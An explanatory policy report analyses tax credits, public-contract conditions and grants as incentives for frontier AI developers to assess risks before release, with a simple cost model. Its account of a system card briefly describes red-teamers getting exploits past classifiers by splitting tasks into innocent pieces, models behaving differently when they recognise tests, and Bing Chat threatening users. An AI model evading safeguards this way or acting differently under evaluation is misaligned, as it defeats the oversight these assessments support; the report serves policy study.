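# Tax incentives, government contracts and philanthropic grants as ways to make AI developers assess risks before release

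## What pre-release risk assessment involves and why developers may do too little of it

Pre-release risk assessment is the work an AI developer does before releasing a model to find out what harm it could cause, how likely that harm is and whether the safeguards are sufficient. It matters most for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies pay for the assessment and any delay it causes, while much of the harm from a dangerous release would fall on people who are not their customers. Economists call such harm an externality and generally expect firms to spend too little on preventing it.

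Governments and charitable foundations could pay for more risk assessment. A government can subtract part of the cost of assessment from a developer's tax bill (a tax credit), or make assessment a condition of public contracts for AI services (procurement). A foundation can attach the same condition to a grant. These are all incentives, which a developer can decline. The alternative is a legal duty, which applies whether or not the developer wants anything from the state and is enforced with penalties.

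### From naming threats to publishing a report

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 is an example of how developers assess risks before release. The two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a public report of more than 200 pages, documents each step of the assessment.

Risk assessment begins by naming the threats, since a tester who does not know which harm to look for will mostly measure general ability. For chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic distinguishes a model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon (CB-1) from one that could substitute for the few specialists able to design a new one (CB-2). Cyberattacks have a similar pair of tiers. Two further threats concern autonomy. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not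 intend, might act covertly where people rely on it heavily. A model able to automate research might speed up a field such as weapons development enough to threaten international security.

Developers next test for dangerous abilities. Anthropic ran many of these tests on a "helpful-only" version, a copy without the usual safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model could do. Experts worked through weapons scenarios with this copy and scored its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (the insight of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median score was 2. Two of the chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0, so such scores depend a good deal on who is asking. Automated tests are less affected by this. The model scored 0.58 on virology questions that include images, against an expert average of 0.221, and in a test built on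 known flaws in the Firefox browser it produced working exploits in 245 of 250 attempts.

Finding out whether ordinary users can get at those abilities requires separate tests of the safeguards. Fable 5.1, the public version, has classifiers, which are filters that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. Anthropic tested them with an automated attacker and also hired outside firms. One firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits out of Fable 5.1, and got none from that model alone. In four sessions, its testers got an exploit by splitting the task into innocent-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the rest.

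METR, an independent evaluator of frontier models, also examined whether Mythos 5.1 could automate AI research. It had access to the model for 10 business days and ran a few tests, but relied mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR concluded that the model probably could not automate research projects lasting several weeks. It said it had not tried to verify whether the model stayed below any particular threshold in Anthropic's policies.

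The developer then compares the results with its thresholds, which takes more judgement than a reader might expect. Anthropic treats CB-1 as crossed because it cannot confidently rule it out. It judges CB-2 not crossed, citing the model's weak original ideas and poor strategic sense. The AI research threshold is crossed if the model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or has dramatically accelerated progress. Anthropic decides this mainly from its staff's daily experience with the model, because many of the older automated tests are too easy for recent models. In a test of influence campaigns, the helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher danger tier. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets. That may well be right, but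 Anthropic itself decided how much weight to give a score that suggested greater danger.

After the comparison, the developer decides whether to release the model, to whom and with what safeguards. Anthropic opened Fable 5.1 to everyone and kept Mythos 5.1, with looser safeguards, for vetted users. It had used the same arrangement in June. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explained that queries on some risky topics went to a weaker model instead. The company tuned that safeguard cautiously enough that it also caught some harmless requests, which inconvenienced customers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced another split release in November.

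Publication is the last step. Anthropic issues a system card for each release and periodic reports covering all its models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August edition, breaks the case for safety into numbered claims, lists the argument's limitations and gives each threat an overall rating. The public version leaves out some sensitive evidence.

### Five marks of a thorough assessment

A company could go through all these steps and learn little. In a thorough assessment, the company covers the serious risks, tries hard to bring out the model's abilities, has outsiders check its work, finishes before release, and is willing to change its release decision based on the results.

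Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, since a model can do damage internally before any customer sees it.

Test scores can depend on how hard testers try to bring out a model's abilities. On ExploitBench, a test that counts how many of 16 steps towards a full software exploit a model achieves, Anthropic recorded an average of 11.80 for Mythos 5.1 in a single uninterrupted attempt. When the testers added a prompt to keep trying each time the model gave up early, the average rose to 12.61. Testing conduct is harder, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum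 LessWrong, reports that in Anthropic's audits of its models' behaviour, reviewers linked the model's internal recognition of a test to a choice it made in 35% of transcripts for Mythos 5.1 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how far this recognition changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how much to discount the results.

The September example involved some outside checking, but Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself and METR relied on what the company told it. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given the record of self-checking in other industries. They propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice in AI at the lowest. The highest level, which they consider not yet feasible, would allow auditors to rule out material deception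 by the company.

The remaining two marks concern timing and consequence. A test that finishes after launch, or too close to it for anyone to act on the results, protects no one in the meantime. Critics often cite OpenAI's hurried testing of GPT-4o in 2024. The clearest recent case of an assessment with consequences is Claude Mythos Preview, for which Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) reported a "striking leap" in test scores. Anthropic at first withheld the model from the public altogether. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Claude Mythos*, called it the first model withheld in this way since OpenAI's GPT-2, and attributed the decision to the model's ability to find unknown flaws in essentially all major software.

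### Why a developer may stop too early

Let *e* be the effort a developer puts into assessing a model, measured for example in weeks of testing. The full cost, *C(e)*, includes staff, computing and outside testers, as well as the sales and market position the developer loses by delaying release. *B(e)* is the developer's own benefit, such as avoiding lawsuits or keeping customers. *X(e)* is the benefit to everyone else.

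The developer wants to maximise *B(e) − C(e)*, so it adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in, where *B′ = C′* (the prime marks the change from a little more effort). Society does best when *B(e) + X(e) − C(e)* is largest, where *B′ + X′ = C′*. As long as more testing still helps outsiders, and each extra week costs more than the one before without bringing greater benefits, the best level of effort for society is higher than the level the developer chooses.

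Suppose, in millions of dollars, that *C = e²*, *B = 8e* and *X = 12e*. The developer stops where 8 = 2*e*, after 4 weeks. The best stopping point for society is where 20 = 2*e*, after 10 weeks. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured *X* for a real model, so the argument establishes the direction of the gap but not its size.

Developers may do far too little to assess the risk of the gravest harms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety where harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. A company also cannot lose more than it owns, however large the disaster.

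Still, *B* is not zero. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. Those businesses bear the cost of the model's errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, so they will pay more for a safer model, and the supplier gains from safety even if nobody can sue it. The supplier may still invest too little, because the fees it negotiates return only part of the value its investment creates. The paper covers only lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophes. Most victims of a biological attack, for example, would have no contract with the developer, so its fees would not reflect their interest in safety.

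The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models this competitive pressure as a race between companies during the period in which AI overtakes human experts. Each company bears only part of the danger that its speed adds, but it keeps the whole advantage of arriving sooner and improves its odds of winning the commercial prize. With three companies, the race takes 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit. These figures depend on assumptions, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Gan holds safety effort fixed and studies only pace, but the model is relevant to assessment because weeks of testing that hold up a release also slow a company down. If only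 one company slows down in the model, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring.

Two other things reduce what a developer gains from assessing risks. First, once it publishes a new testing method, its rivals can use the method without paying to develop it, so they get part of the benefit. Developers sometimes avoid this problem by sharing the work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, for example, all contributed to ExploitGym, a public test of hacking ability led by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. Second, bad findings can hurt the company that publishes them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which threatened some of its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone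 wrong, which the paper attributes to the company's interest in public relations.

The effort developers now put into risk assessment may differ from what they would choose without outside pressure. Anthropic also uses its framework for assessing severe risks to comply with laws in California and the European Union, so its September system card already reflects some of that pressure.

### The private shortfall and three ways to cover it

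Suppose a government or a foundation wants assessment up to a standard *e₀*, and the developer would by itself stop at the lower level *eₚ*. The private shortfall, *D*, is what the developer loses by meeting the standard:

*D = [B(eₚ) − C(eₚ)] − [B(e₀) − C(e₀)]*

In the example, the developer gains 32 − 16 = $16 million if it stops at 4 weeks and loses 100 − 80 = $20 million if it goes on to 10, so *D* is $36 million. Everyone else gains 12 × 6 = $72 million from the extra weeks, so the standard is worth having even though the developer would not choose it. A standard of 7 weeks would cost the developer only $9 million and bring others $36 million. The developer recovers most of the cost of the first weeks beyond its own choice, but each further week adds a larger net loss.

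A tax credit lowers the cost of each additional week of testing. The developer now stops where *B′ = C′ − sK′*, where *K(e)* is the part of the cost that qualifies for the credit and *s* is the credit rate. The developer can claim salaries and testers' fees, but not sales lost to delay, so *K* may be much smaller than *C*. If a quarter of the cost qualifies, a 20% credit moves the developer from 4 weeks to about 4.2, and even a 100% credit moves it only to 5.3. About nine-tenths of the money from the 20% credit would also go to testing that the developer was going to do anyway, which is a failure of additionality (the subsidy's power to bring about work that would not otherwise happen). An incremental credit, paid only on spending above a baseline such as last year's, reduces that waste. A government could instead pay the credit only to developers that meet the whole standard, in which case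 the credit succeeds if *sK(e₀)* is at least *D*.

Contracts and grants are all-or-nothing offers of that kind. The developer accepts if the net value of the offer, *V*, is at least *D*. Net value is well below the announced sum, because the developer must subtract the cost of doing the work and what the same staff and chips would have earned elsewhere. If *D* is $36 million, the developer accepts an offer worth $40 million net and does the full 10 weeks of assessment, but rejects one worth $30 million net and does only the 4 weeks it had planned.

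Under a penalty, a developer that cares only about money complies when *qF* is at least *D*, where *q* is the chance of being caught if it falls short and *F* is the fine. With a one-in-four chance of detection, the fine in the example must be at least $144 million. The developer can't decline a penalty as it could a grant or contract, though it might leave the market.

All these conditions assume that whoever pays or punishes the developer can tell 10 weeks of real testing from 10 weeks of token testing. They also assume that *D* is fixed, but part of it depends on rivals. If every competitor has to meet the same standard, a developer loses less by waiting, so *D* is smaller. A law can impose a common standard directly, whereas an incentive creates one only if the main competitors all accept the incentive.

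### Four views on who should act

Supporters of tax incentives compare safety testing to research, which governments already subsidise through the tax system because its results also benefit people outside the firm that pays for it. They want to make assessment cheaper for developers and let them decide how best to do it.

Supporters of conditions in public contracts see the state as a large customer entitled to insist on the quality of what it buys. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into procurement contracts, with the strictest terms for fields such as health and defence.

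The argument for conditional grants is that foundations can act before a legislature does and can pay for work that no customer has asked for. They could fund developers, or the outside testers and researchers needed for a credible assessment, on condition that the work is done before release.

Advocates of legal duties argue that people exposed to a danger they did not choose should not have to depend on whether a developer accepts a financial incentive. They want a requirement that also covers companies that would turn the money down, and the first laws of this kind are already in force.

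## The case for tax incentives

Governments already give companies tax credits for research. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Tax Credit* (2022), a briefing for American legislators, cites studies that estimate society's average return on research at two to four times the company's. Supporters of a tax credit for AI safety apply the same reasoning to work that makes models less dangerous.

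### Rewarding safety without penalising capability

In *Racing to Safety* (2026), the legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel start from American politics. The White House describes AI as a race that the United States must win, and its AI Action Plan directs agencies to remove regulatory barriers. Many lawmakers fear that safety rules would slow American companies but not Chinese ones. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say developers spend tens to hundreds of times more on making their systems powerful than on making them safe, because they keep the rewards of more powerful systems but share the gravest risks with everyone else.

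They argue that "tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable." Suppose a developer has one free research team and $10 million to spend. A capability project would bring in $12 million and a safety project $10.5 million, so it picks the capability project. A 25% tax credit would add $2.5 million to the return on the safety project, raising it to $13 million and making it the more profitable choice. The capability project would still return $12 million, whereas a tax or a ban would have to reduce that return to change the developer's choice.

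Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, adds that a senator can vote for a tax credit without arguing for restrictions on an American company. Congress could also raise the credit's rate if AI advanced faster, or cut it if progress stalled. Arbel also expects the practices that credits encourage to help later regulators.

This argument is about the US federal government. California and the European Union already impose some legal duties on developers, so a credit is not the only tool available there. Arbel also writes that credits do not slow development, which is part of their political appeal. But an assessment that can change a release decision will sometimes delay a release.

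### Credits for developers and buyers, and a way to take them back

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose tax credits for safety research and for buyers of safe systems, and a way for the government to recover tax benefits from unsafe developers. They published an earlier version as a draft, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025).

Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft, lists what the research credit would cover: training staff in secure design, research on making systems behave as intended, tests of resistance to attack, and tools for understanding how a model reaches its decisions. Eyal and Arbel admit that nobody can yet measure safety work precisely. They would start with broad categories of spending that an auditor can verify and refine the categories later, because waiting for a perfect measure would favour capability work.

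The buyers' credit would give certified systems a price advantage. In Arbel's example, a business chooses between two AI providers, and only one comes with a tax credit of 10% per token (the small unit of text by which providers usually charge). To qualify, a system would need a certificate covering qualities that customers might not pay for otherwise, such as resistance to manipulation and safeguards against autonomous misuse. Arbel compares this to tax advantages for energy-efficient products, which led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign goods for the American market. Foreign AI developers also want American customers, so the credit could influence companies that American regulators cannot easily reach.

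The buyers' credit could cover more than the cost of testing because its value grows with sales. A developer that sells $500 million of certified services brings its customers $50 million in credits, and can keep part of that by charging more than an uncertified rival. In the earlier example, ten weeks of testing left the developer $36 million worse off than four weeks did, so it would have to keep 72% of that $50 million to break even. But the government would pay the credit on every certified sale, including sales by developers that would have met the standard anyway.

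A developer could also release a model first and get the certificate later, losing only the credits on its early sales. To reward assessment before release, the law would have to deny credits to any model that went on sale uncertified, even if it was certified later. Certifiers would then have to work quickly to avoid delaying releases.

The third instrument, recapture, lets the government take back a tax benefit it has already given. In the draft, as Narotzki describes it, a developer would repay its credits if its system caused a significant safety failure. Penalties would fund independent safety research and better benchmarks. Eyal has since written a model bill that would apply recapture more widely. According to Harpaz (2026), it would make innovation incentives in general depend on a company's environmental, social and governance record.

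The government can recapture only what it has paid. If a developer has received $35 million in credits and more careful testing would cut its chance of a serious failure from 10% to 5%, the testing saves it an expected $1.75 million in repayments. A developer that never claimed the credit has nothing to repay. Recapture might also tempt a company to keep quiet about a fault it finds after release, unless the law is lenient towards companies that report faults.

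### The orphan drug model

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel base their research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. Drug companies had neglected rare diseases because too few patients would buy the medicines, so Congress offered to pay part of the cost of testing them.

The U.S. Code's *Clinical testing expenses for certain drugs for rare diseases or conditions* sets out the rules for the credit. The credit was originally worth 50% of what a company spent on human trials, but Congress cut it to 25% starting in 2018. According to PolicyRisk's summary, a disease is rare if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, or if the company cannot expect to recover its costs from American sales. The credit covers trials held after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) designates the product an orphan drug and before it approves the drug for that use. There is no baseline, so a company earns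 the credit from the first dollar it spends on these trials.

Arbel argues that drug companies already had plenty of money, and that the credit worked by changing how they allocated it. In Arbel's view, AI developers have a similar allocation problem. OpenAI publicly promised a safety team 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time but, by Arbel's account, gave the team only 1% to 2%. A credit would be small beside OpenAI's budget, but it might sway a research director deciding which team gets the next cluster of chips. Arbel also points to the hundreds of orphan drugs approved since 1983, though the Act offered companies rewards besides the credit.

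The analogy with the orphan drug credit works better for safety research than for testing a model before release. American law generally forbids companies to sell a new drug without trials, so the credit only had to encourage them to develop drugs they would otherwise have ignored. The FDA then judged the results. No American agency has to approve an AI model before it goes on sale, so there is no official point at which testing is complete. A credit for AI assessment would have to give developers a reason to test and also set the standard for judging the tests.

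### The 25% credit proposed to Congress

In March 2025 a technology advocacy group put a simpler scheme to Congress. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposed a 25% credit for research on AI security and responsible development, in eight areas ranging from defence against attacks to privacy and fairness. To claim it, a developer would have to:

- spend more on this research than it did the year before;
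- publish its findings, leaving out sensitive details where necessary;
- maintain a public Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how its precautions will keep pace with its models' abilities and includes a framework for assessing risk.

The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the scheme, with technical advice from other agencies. It would end after ten years, which would give companies time to plan and Congress a reason to review it.

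Haykel notes in *AI Security Tax Incentives* that safety research benefits people other than the developer, and that developers may believe it slows their products down. Competition with rival countries adds to the pressure for speed, although control over AI becomes more important to national security as systems become more powerful.

Haykel supports this with two cases from OpenAI. In 2023, the company announced a "superalignment" team to work on severe risks from AI, but it disbanded the team less than a year later. In 2024, OpenAI's Preparedness Team reportedly rushed its safety evaluations of GPT-4o to keep the company's market advantage. An internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own limits on harmful persuasion.

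A tax credit suits the superalignment team's case better than the GPT-4o testers'. The team was short of computing power, which a credit makes cheaper, while the testers were short of time. A credit would not have made up for the sales OpenAI feared losing through delay, so at best it would have bought more testing in the same few days.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wanted the credit in that year's budget reconciliation bill, which the Senate could pass by simple majority. Axios judged that lawmakers would probably find financial incentives more acceptable than rules, since Republicans had almost no interest in new AI regulation. The bill became law in July 2025 without the credit. Large bills leave out many ideas for many reasons, so the omission is weak evidence about the proposal's merits, but it does show that a credit can fail even when its supporters pitch it as the easier alternative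 to regulation.

### How the baseline can cancel the credit

Haykel's numerical example leaves it unclear whether the incentive is a tax credit or an income exemption. An imaginary developer called Matrix has an income of $1 billion and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel calls 25% of that spending, or $10 million, the tax-exempt portion of the company's income. But a $10 million credit reduces a tax bill by $10 million, while exempting $10 million of income from the 21% corporate tax saves only $2.1 million. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Tax incentives for AI safety*, considers letting developers deduct an extra 50% of their safety spending, which would save Matrix $4.2 million. Its author ends up doubting that the idea is promising.

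The example also applies the 25% rate to all of Matrix's spending, although the proposal requires spending to rise. The credit could apply only to the increase, or the increase could be a condition for receiving credit on the full amount. If qualifying spending rises from $100 million to $140 million, the developer gets $10 million under the first rule and $35 million under the second. The table extends this case by two years and adds a third rule, which uses a fixed baseline.

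| Rule | Year 1: spends $140m | Year 2: spends $160m | Year 3: spends $160m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the rise since last year | $10m | $5m | $0 |
| 25% of all spending, if it has risen | $35m | $40m | $0 |
| 25% of spending above a fixed $100m | $10m | $15m | $15m |

Suppose the developer spends an extra $10 million in the first year, for a total of $150 million, and doesn't change its later plans. Under the first rule it gets a credit of $12.5 million that year and $2.5 million the next. The total is $15 million, the same as it would have got without the extra work. Each extra dollar earns 25 cents now but raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which costs the developer 25 cents of next year's credit if spending is still rising.

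All the developer gains is getting the money a year earlier. If *r* is its annual discount rate, the extra dollar earns

*0.25 − 0.25/(1 + r)*

At a rate of 10%, that is about 2.3 cents. A developer that raises its annual spending from $100 million to $140 million and keeps it there for ten years spends an extra $400 million and receives a one-time $10 million.

Developers collect more in credits when their spending is uneven. A developer that alternates between spending $140 million and $100 million a year for ten years collects $50 million in credits, while one that spends a steady $120 million a year collects $5 million, although both spend the same total. Testing costs tend to bunch around major releases, so some developers could collect credits for ordinary ups and downs in their spending.

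For most of its first decade, the American research credit rewarded spending above a baseline, usually the average of the previous three years' research spending, so spending more in one year could reduce the credit in later years. Hall (1993), in *R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s*, found that the actual incentive stayed around 4%, although the official rate was 20% to 25%. Hall noted that for a firm that always paid tax, the effective credit would have been zero if a dollar later were worth as much as a dollar now. Fast-growing firms could do even worse because they could claim on no more than half of their current spending. An extra dollar might earn them half the credit immediately but reduce their credits by the full amount over the next three years.

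From 1990, Congress tied the baseline to a company's past ratio of research to sales. Companies can now choose a simpler credit instead, worth 14% of research spending above half the average of the previous three years. This credit still has a weaker version of the old problem, because spending more now raises the baseline for later years. An extra dollar of research earns 14 cents in credit but reduces later credits by up to 7 cents.

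The whole-sum rule keeps the full 25-cent reward in any year when spending rises, but much of the money goes to existing work. Of the $35 million in the first year, $25 million rewards the $100 million the developer was already spending. In the third year, the developer loses a $40 million credit because its spending stayed level, and it could have kept it by spending slightly more. The developer would do best to raise its spending a little every year and avoid any large increase that would be hard to exceed the next year.

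A fixed baseline avoids these problems but goes out of date quickly in a growing industry. If safety spending would have reached $500 million in a few years anyway, a $100 million baseline would cost the government $100 million a year without adding any safety work. GAO, Congress's auditor, reported a similar problem in *Tax Policy* (2009), finding that a substantial portion of the research credit was a windfall for work that companies would have done anyway. A baseline set as a share of each developer's total research spending would grow with the company but would also give developers more reason to relabel capability work as safety work.

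### What the existing research credit covers

American developers can probably claim the existing research credit for some safety work. The U.S. Code's *Credit for increasing research activities* (section 41) covers experiments aimed at improving a product's function, performance, reliability or quality. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, which contains the Treasury's detailed rules, gives the example of a company that qualifies by designing and testing several ways of spreading traffic across its servers. A developer that compares several designs for a filter against dangerous requests does much the same thing.

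Assessing a finished model is less likely to qualify. Section 41 excludes "routine or ordinary testing or inspection for quality control". In the Treasury's example, a manufacturer gets no credit for checking that new paint nozzles work as their maker specified. Running a standard set of tests on each new model looks more like that kind of check than like design work. Inventing a new kind of test is more likely to qualify if the developer uses it to improve the model.

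Timing is another obstacle, because Section 41 does not cover research done after commercial production begins. The Treasury considers production to have begun once a product is ready for sale or meets the company's own basic requirements, and it also treats debugging flaws as work done after that point. A developer could argue that a model is not ready for sale until it has passed its safety assessment, which is more convincing if the company has held back models because of test results. Drug companies don't need this argument because a special Treasury rule protects clinical trials from the exclusion.

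Several other limits matter for AI:

- **Social science.** Section 41 excludes social science research, which could rule out studies of whether a model changes people's beliefs, the danger at issue with GPT-4o.
- **Location.** Work done outside the United States does not count, so a developer could not claim for tests that a British firm ran in London.
- **Outside testers.** Only 65% of payments to most outside researchers count, while a developer can claim all the eligible wages of its own staff. The law therefore gives more support to a company that tests its own model than to one that hires independent testers.
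- **Equipment.** Companies can claim for renting computers but not for the cost of their own chips and buildings. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that costs outside the credit, including overheads and staff benefits, make up a quarter to a half of business research spending.

Congress could avoid most of this by writing a separate definition. It did so for orphan drugs, where the U.S. Code uses section 41's list of expenses but substitutes "clinical testing" for "qualified research" and counts 100% of payments to outside testers. An AI law could do the same with risk assessment if its drafters could specify what a proper assessment includes.

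### What a credit is worth to a loss-making developer

A tax credit gives no immediate help to a company that owes no tax. The research credit is nonrefundable, so the government does not pay out any unused part in cash. The company can apply that part to the previous year's tax or keep it for up to 20 years. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies cannot use roughly half of their credits in the year they claim them.

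A tax credit is worth less the longer a developer must wait to use it. At a 10% discount rate, a $10 million credit that a developer can first use in five years is worth $6.2 million today, and one it can first use in ten years is worth $3.9 million. Only companies with annual receipts below $5 million can use the credit against payroll taxes instead, which excludes any frontier developer.

A developer inside a profitable group, such as Google, can use a credit immediately. A younger company that is still losing money gets less from it, even though its need for revenue may give it more reason to release early. Haykel suggests making the credit refundable, so that the government pays cash, or transferable, so that the developer can sell it to a company that owes tax. Originally, companies could not even save the orphan drug credit for later. The FDA's *Tax Credit for Testing Expenses for Drugs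 for Rare Diseases or Conditions* records that Congress added that option in 1996.

Refunds would not stop companies from using the money to pay researchers more for the same work. The Congressional Research Service warns of this risk with the research credit, for which wages made up 70% of qualifying spending in 2014. It could easily happen in AI safety, where few people have the necessary skills and training more people takes time.

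### Paying for research or for an assessment

Safety research and risk assessment overlap, but a government could fund a lot of one and get little of the other. Research produces knowledge and methods, such as a new test of hacking ability, that many developers can use. It can continue for years whether or not any given model is safe. An assessment applies those methods to one model and has to finish in time to affect the decision to release it.

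Under the proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a developer could publish excellent research all year, claim the tax credit and then release a model after a week of hurried tests. The developer's published policy would have to include a framework for assessing risk, and Haykel also wants it to state what the developer will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. But the developer qualifies by publishing these commitments and keeping them up to date, and neither Haykel nor the original memo proposes taking the credit away if the developer breaks them.

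Research can still improve assessment indirectly, by making tests cheaper or quicker so that developers can learn more before they release a model. Arbel adds that researchers do not yet know enough to write good standards for AI safety. Scores on many safety benchmarks rise as models become more capable, which makes it hard to tell whether the models have become safer.

A credit that depended on meeting a set standard before release would directly target assessment, but it would not cover sales lost to delay. In the earlier example, only $25 million of the cost of ten weeks of assessment qualified. A 25% credit would pay $6.25 million, and even a 100% credit would fall short of the $36 million the developer needs to accept the standard. A seven-week standard is more realistic because the developer would accept it for $9 million, but the credit would still have to cover about 73% of the qualifying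 costs.

A developer that could test quickly would need less. But the example suggests that the buyers' credit, despite its cost to the government, may suit assessment better than the research credit. The value of the buyers' credit depends on sales, so it can compensate a developer for delay as well as for the tests.

### Corrective taxes and refundable deposits

The tax system can also penalise developers. A corrective (Pigouvian) tax charges a company for the harm it does to others, so that the company takes that harm into account. Eyal and Arbel's 2025 draft included tax surcharges for developers that created preventable safety risks. The three main instruments in their published article include recapture but no surcharge, which is consistent with their promise not to make capability research unprofitable.

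Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a corrective tax could use an existing system of collection and auditing, and that the revenue could pay for AI oversight. Congress could also pass such a tax through budget reconciliation. They warn that some harms are hard to measure and that companies might move their work abroad. The difficulty of measuring harm is the main problem for pre-release assessment. A tax on electricity would be easy to collect, but developers would pay as much for a carefully tested model as for an untested one. Taxing a model based on its danger would require someone to assess it first.

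A refundable deposit doesn't require anyone to estimate the danger in advance. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) briefly suggest that developers pay a deposit and get it back with interest after a set period if their model has caused no safety issues. The government would already hold the money if something went wrong, whereas it might struggle to collect a fine from a bankrupt company. But the deposit might have to be very large. If testing for ten weeks instead of four cut the developer's chance of losing its deposit by five percentage points, the deposit would have to be $720 million to make up for the $36 million shortfall. Lawmakers would also have to decide what counts as a safety issue and how long to hold the money, since some harms may not appear until years after a release.

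## The case for conditions in public contracts

A legislature has to create tax credits and deposits, but a public buyer can often set its own terms, because developers want its money and it decides how to spend it. Supporters of contract conditions want governments to buy AI only from developers that assess their models thoroughly before release.

### Setting terms without a new law

American agencies have already attached terms to AI purchases without waiting for Congress. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) describes a July 2025 executive order that requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts across the federal government, proposed a standard clause for AI. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions*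 (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the GSA was acting on guidance from the White House budget office. The final clause took effect on 19 October, less than eight months after the first draft. In 2025, by contrast, Congress did not pass the tax credit proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation.

GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a standing exception to its own purchasing regulation, which was faster than formal rulemaking. Its June request for comments, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), had left open which of the two it would use. GSA still has to follow with rulemaking, but contracting officers can use the clause in the meantime.

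This power has limits. In 2021 President Biden ordered federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19, and several courts blocked the order because they thought it exceeded his authority over purchasing. An agency has a stronger legal case when a condition concerns the quality of what it is buying, and a model's safety is fairly easy to present as part of its quality.

A buyer can also make the seller produce the evidence. A regulator that wants to fine a developer for poor testing has to catch it first, and may fail to, so the fine has to be larger than the shortfall. A buyer that pays only after receiving a satisfactory report doesn't have to catch anyone, because a developer with no report gets no money. Withholding $36 million is therefore enough to make up for a shortfall of $36 million. The buyer still needs to be able to recognise a bad report.

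Contracts are less certain than tax credits, because a developer can do the work and then lose the bid. If *π* is the profit from a contract and *p* is the chance of winning it, a developer that cares only about money does the extra assessment when *pπ* is at least *D*, the private shortfall. Suppose a contract would bring in $45 million in profit and the developer has a 40% chance of winning. The expected gain is $18 million, half of the $36 million it needs, so it doesn't bid. If a second agency offers a similar contract and accepts the same assessment, the expected gain reaches $36 million and the developer has reason to do the full ten weeks. With *n* such contracts the condition becomes

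*n × p × π ≥ D*

because the developer assesses a model once, however many customers rely on the result. This is the best argument for a common standard across public buyers. It fails if each agency insists on its own tests, since *D* then grows along with *n*.

Private buyers can set similar conditions. *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) goes through the GSA clause paragraph by paragraph and recommends that companies copy parts of it when they renew their AI contracts. This is one blogger's advice and doesn't show that companies are doing so. The standard has not yet spread throughout the federal government either. Outside experts are still pressing the council that writes the government-wide purchasing rules to set standards for AI, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026).

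### From the first bid to termination

An agency could make an assessment of the developer's model a condition of bidding. This would add to the checks American contracting officers must already make that a supplier has the finances, record and integrity to do the job. A developer that failed the assessment would lose any chance at the contract. But because bidders either pass or fail, they have no reason to make improvements that would still leave them short of the standard, or to exceed it. American law also bars agencies from restricting competition more than their needs require, so it is risky to set a standard that only one developer can meet.

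Scoring the bids gives developers a reason to do better at every level. Suppose an agency awards 60 points for price, 30 for quality and 10 for risk assessment, and gives the cheapest bidder all 60 price points and the others a proportionate share. A developer with a thin assessment bids $100 million and gets no points for it. A rival of equal quality with a full ten points for assessment can bid up to $120 million before it loses, since

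*60 × (100 ÷ 120) + 10 = 60*

The ten points are therefore worth up to $20 million to the more careful bidder. Assessment would need about 16 points to be worth $36 million on a contract of this size. Federal agencies often weigh such factors by judgement instead of by formula, but they face the same trade-off, and under either method a careless bidder can still win by cutting its price.

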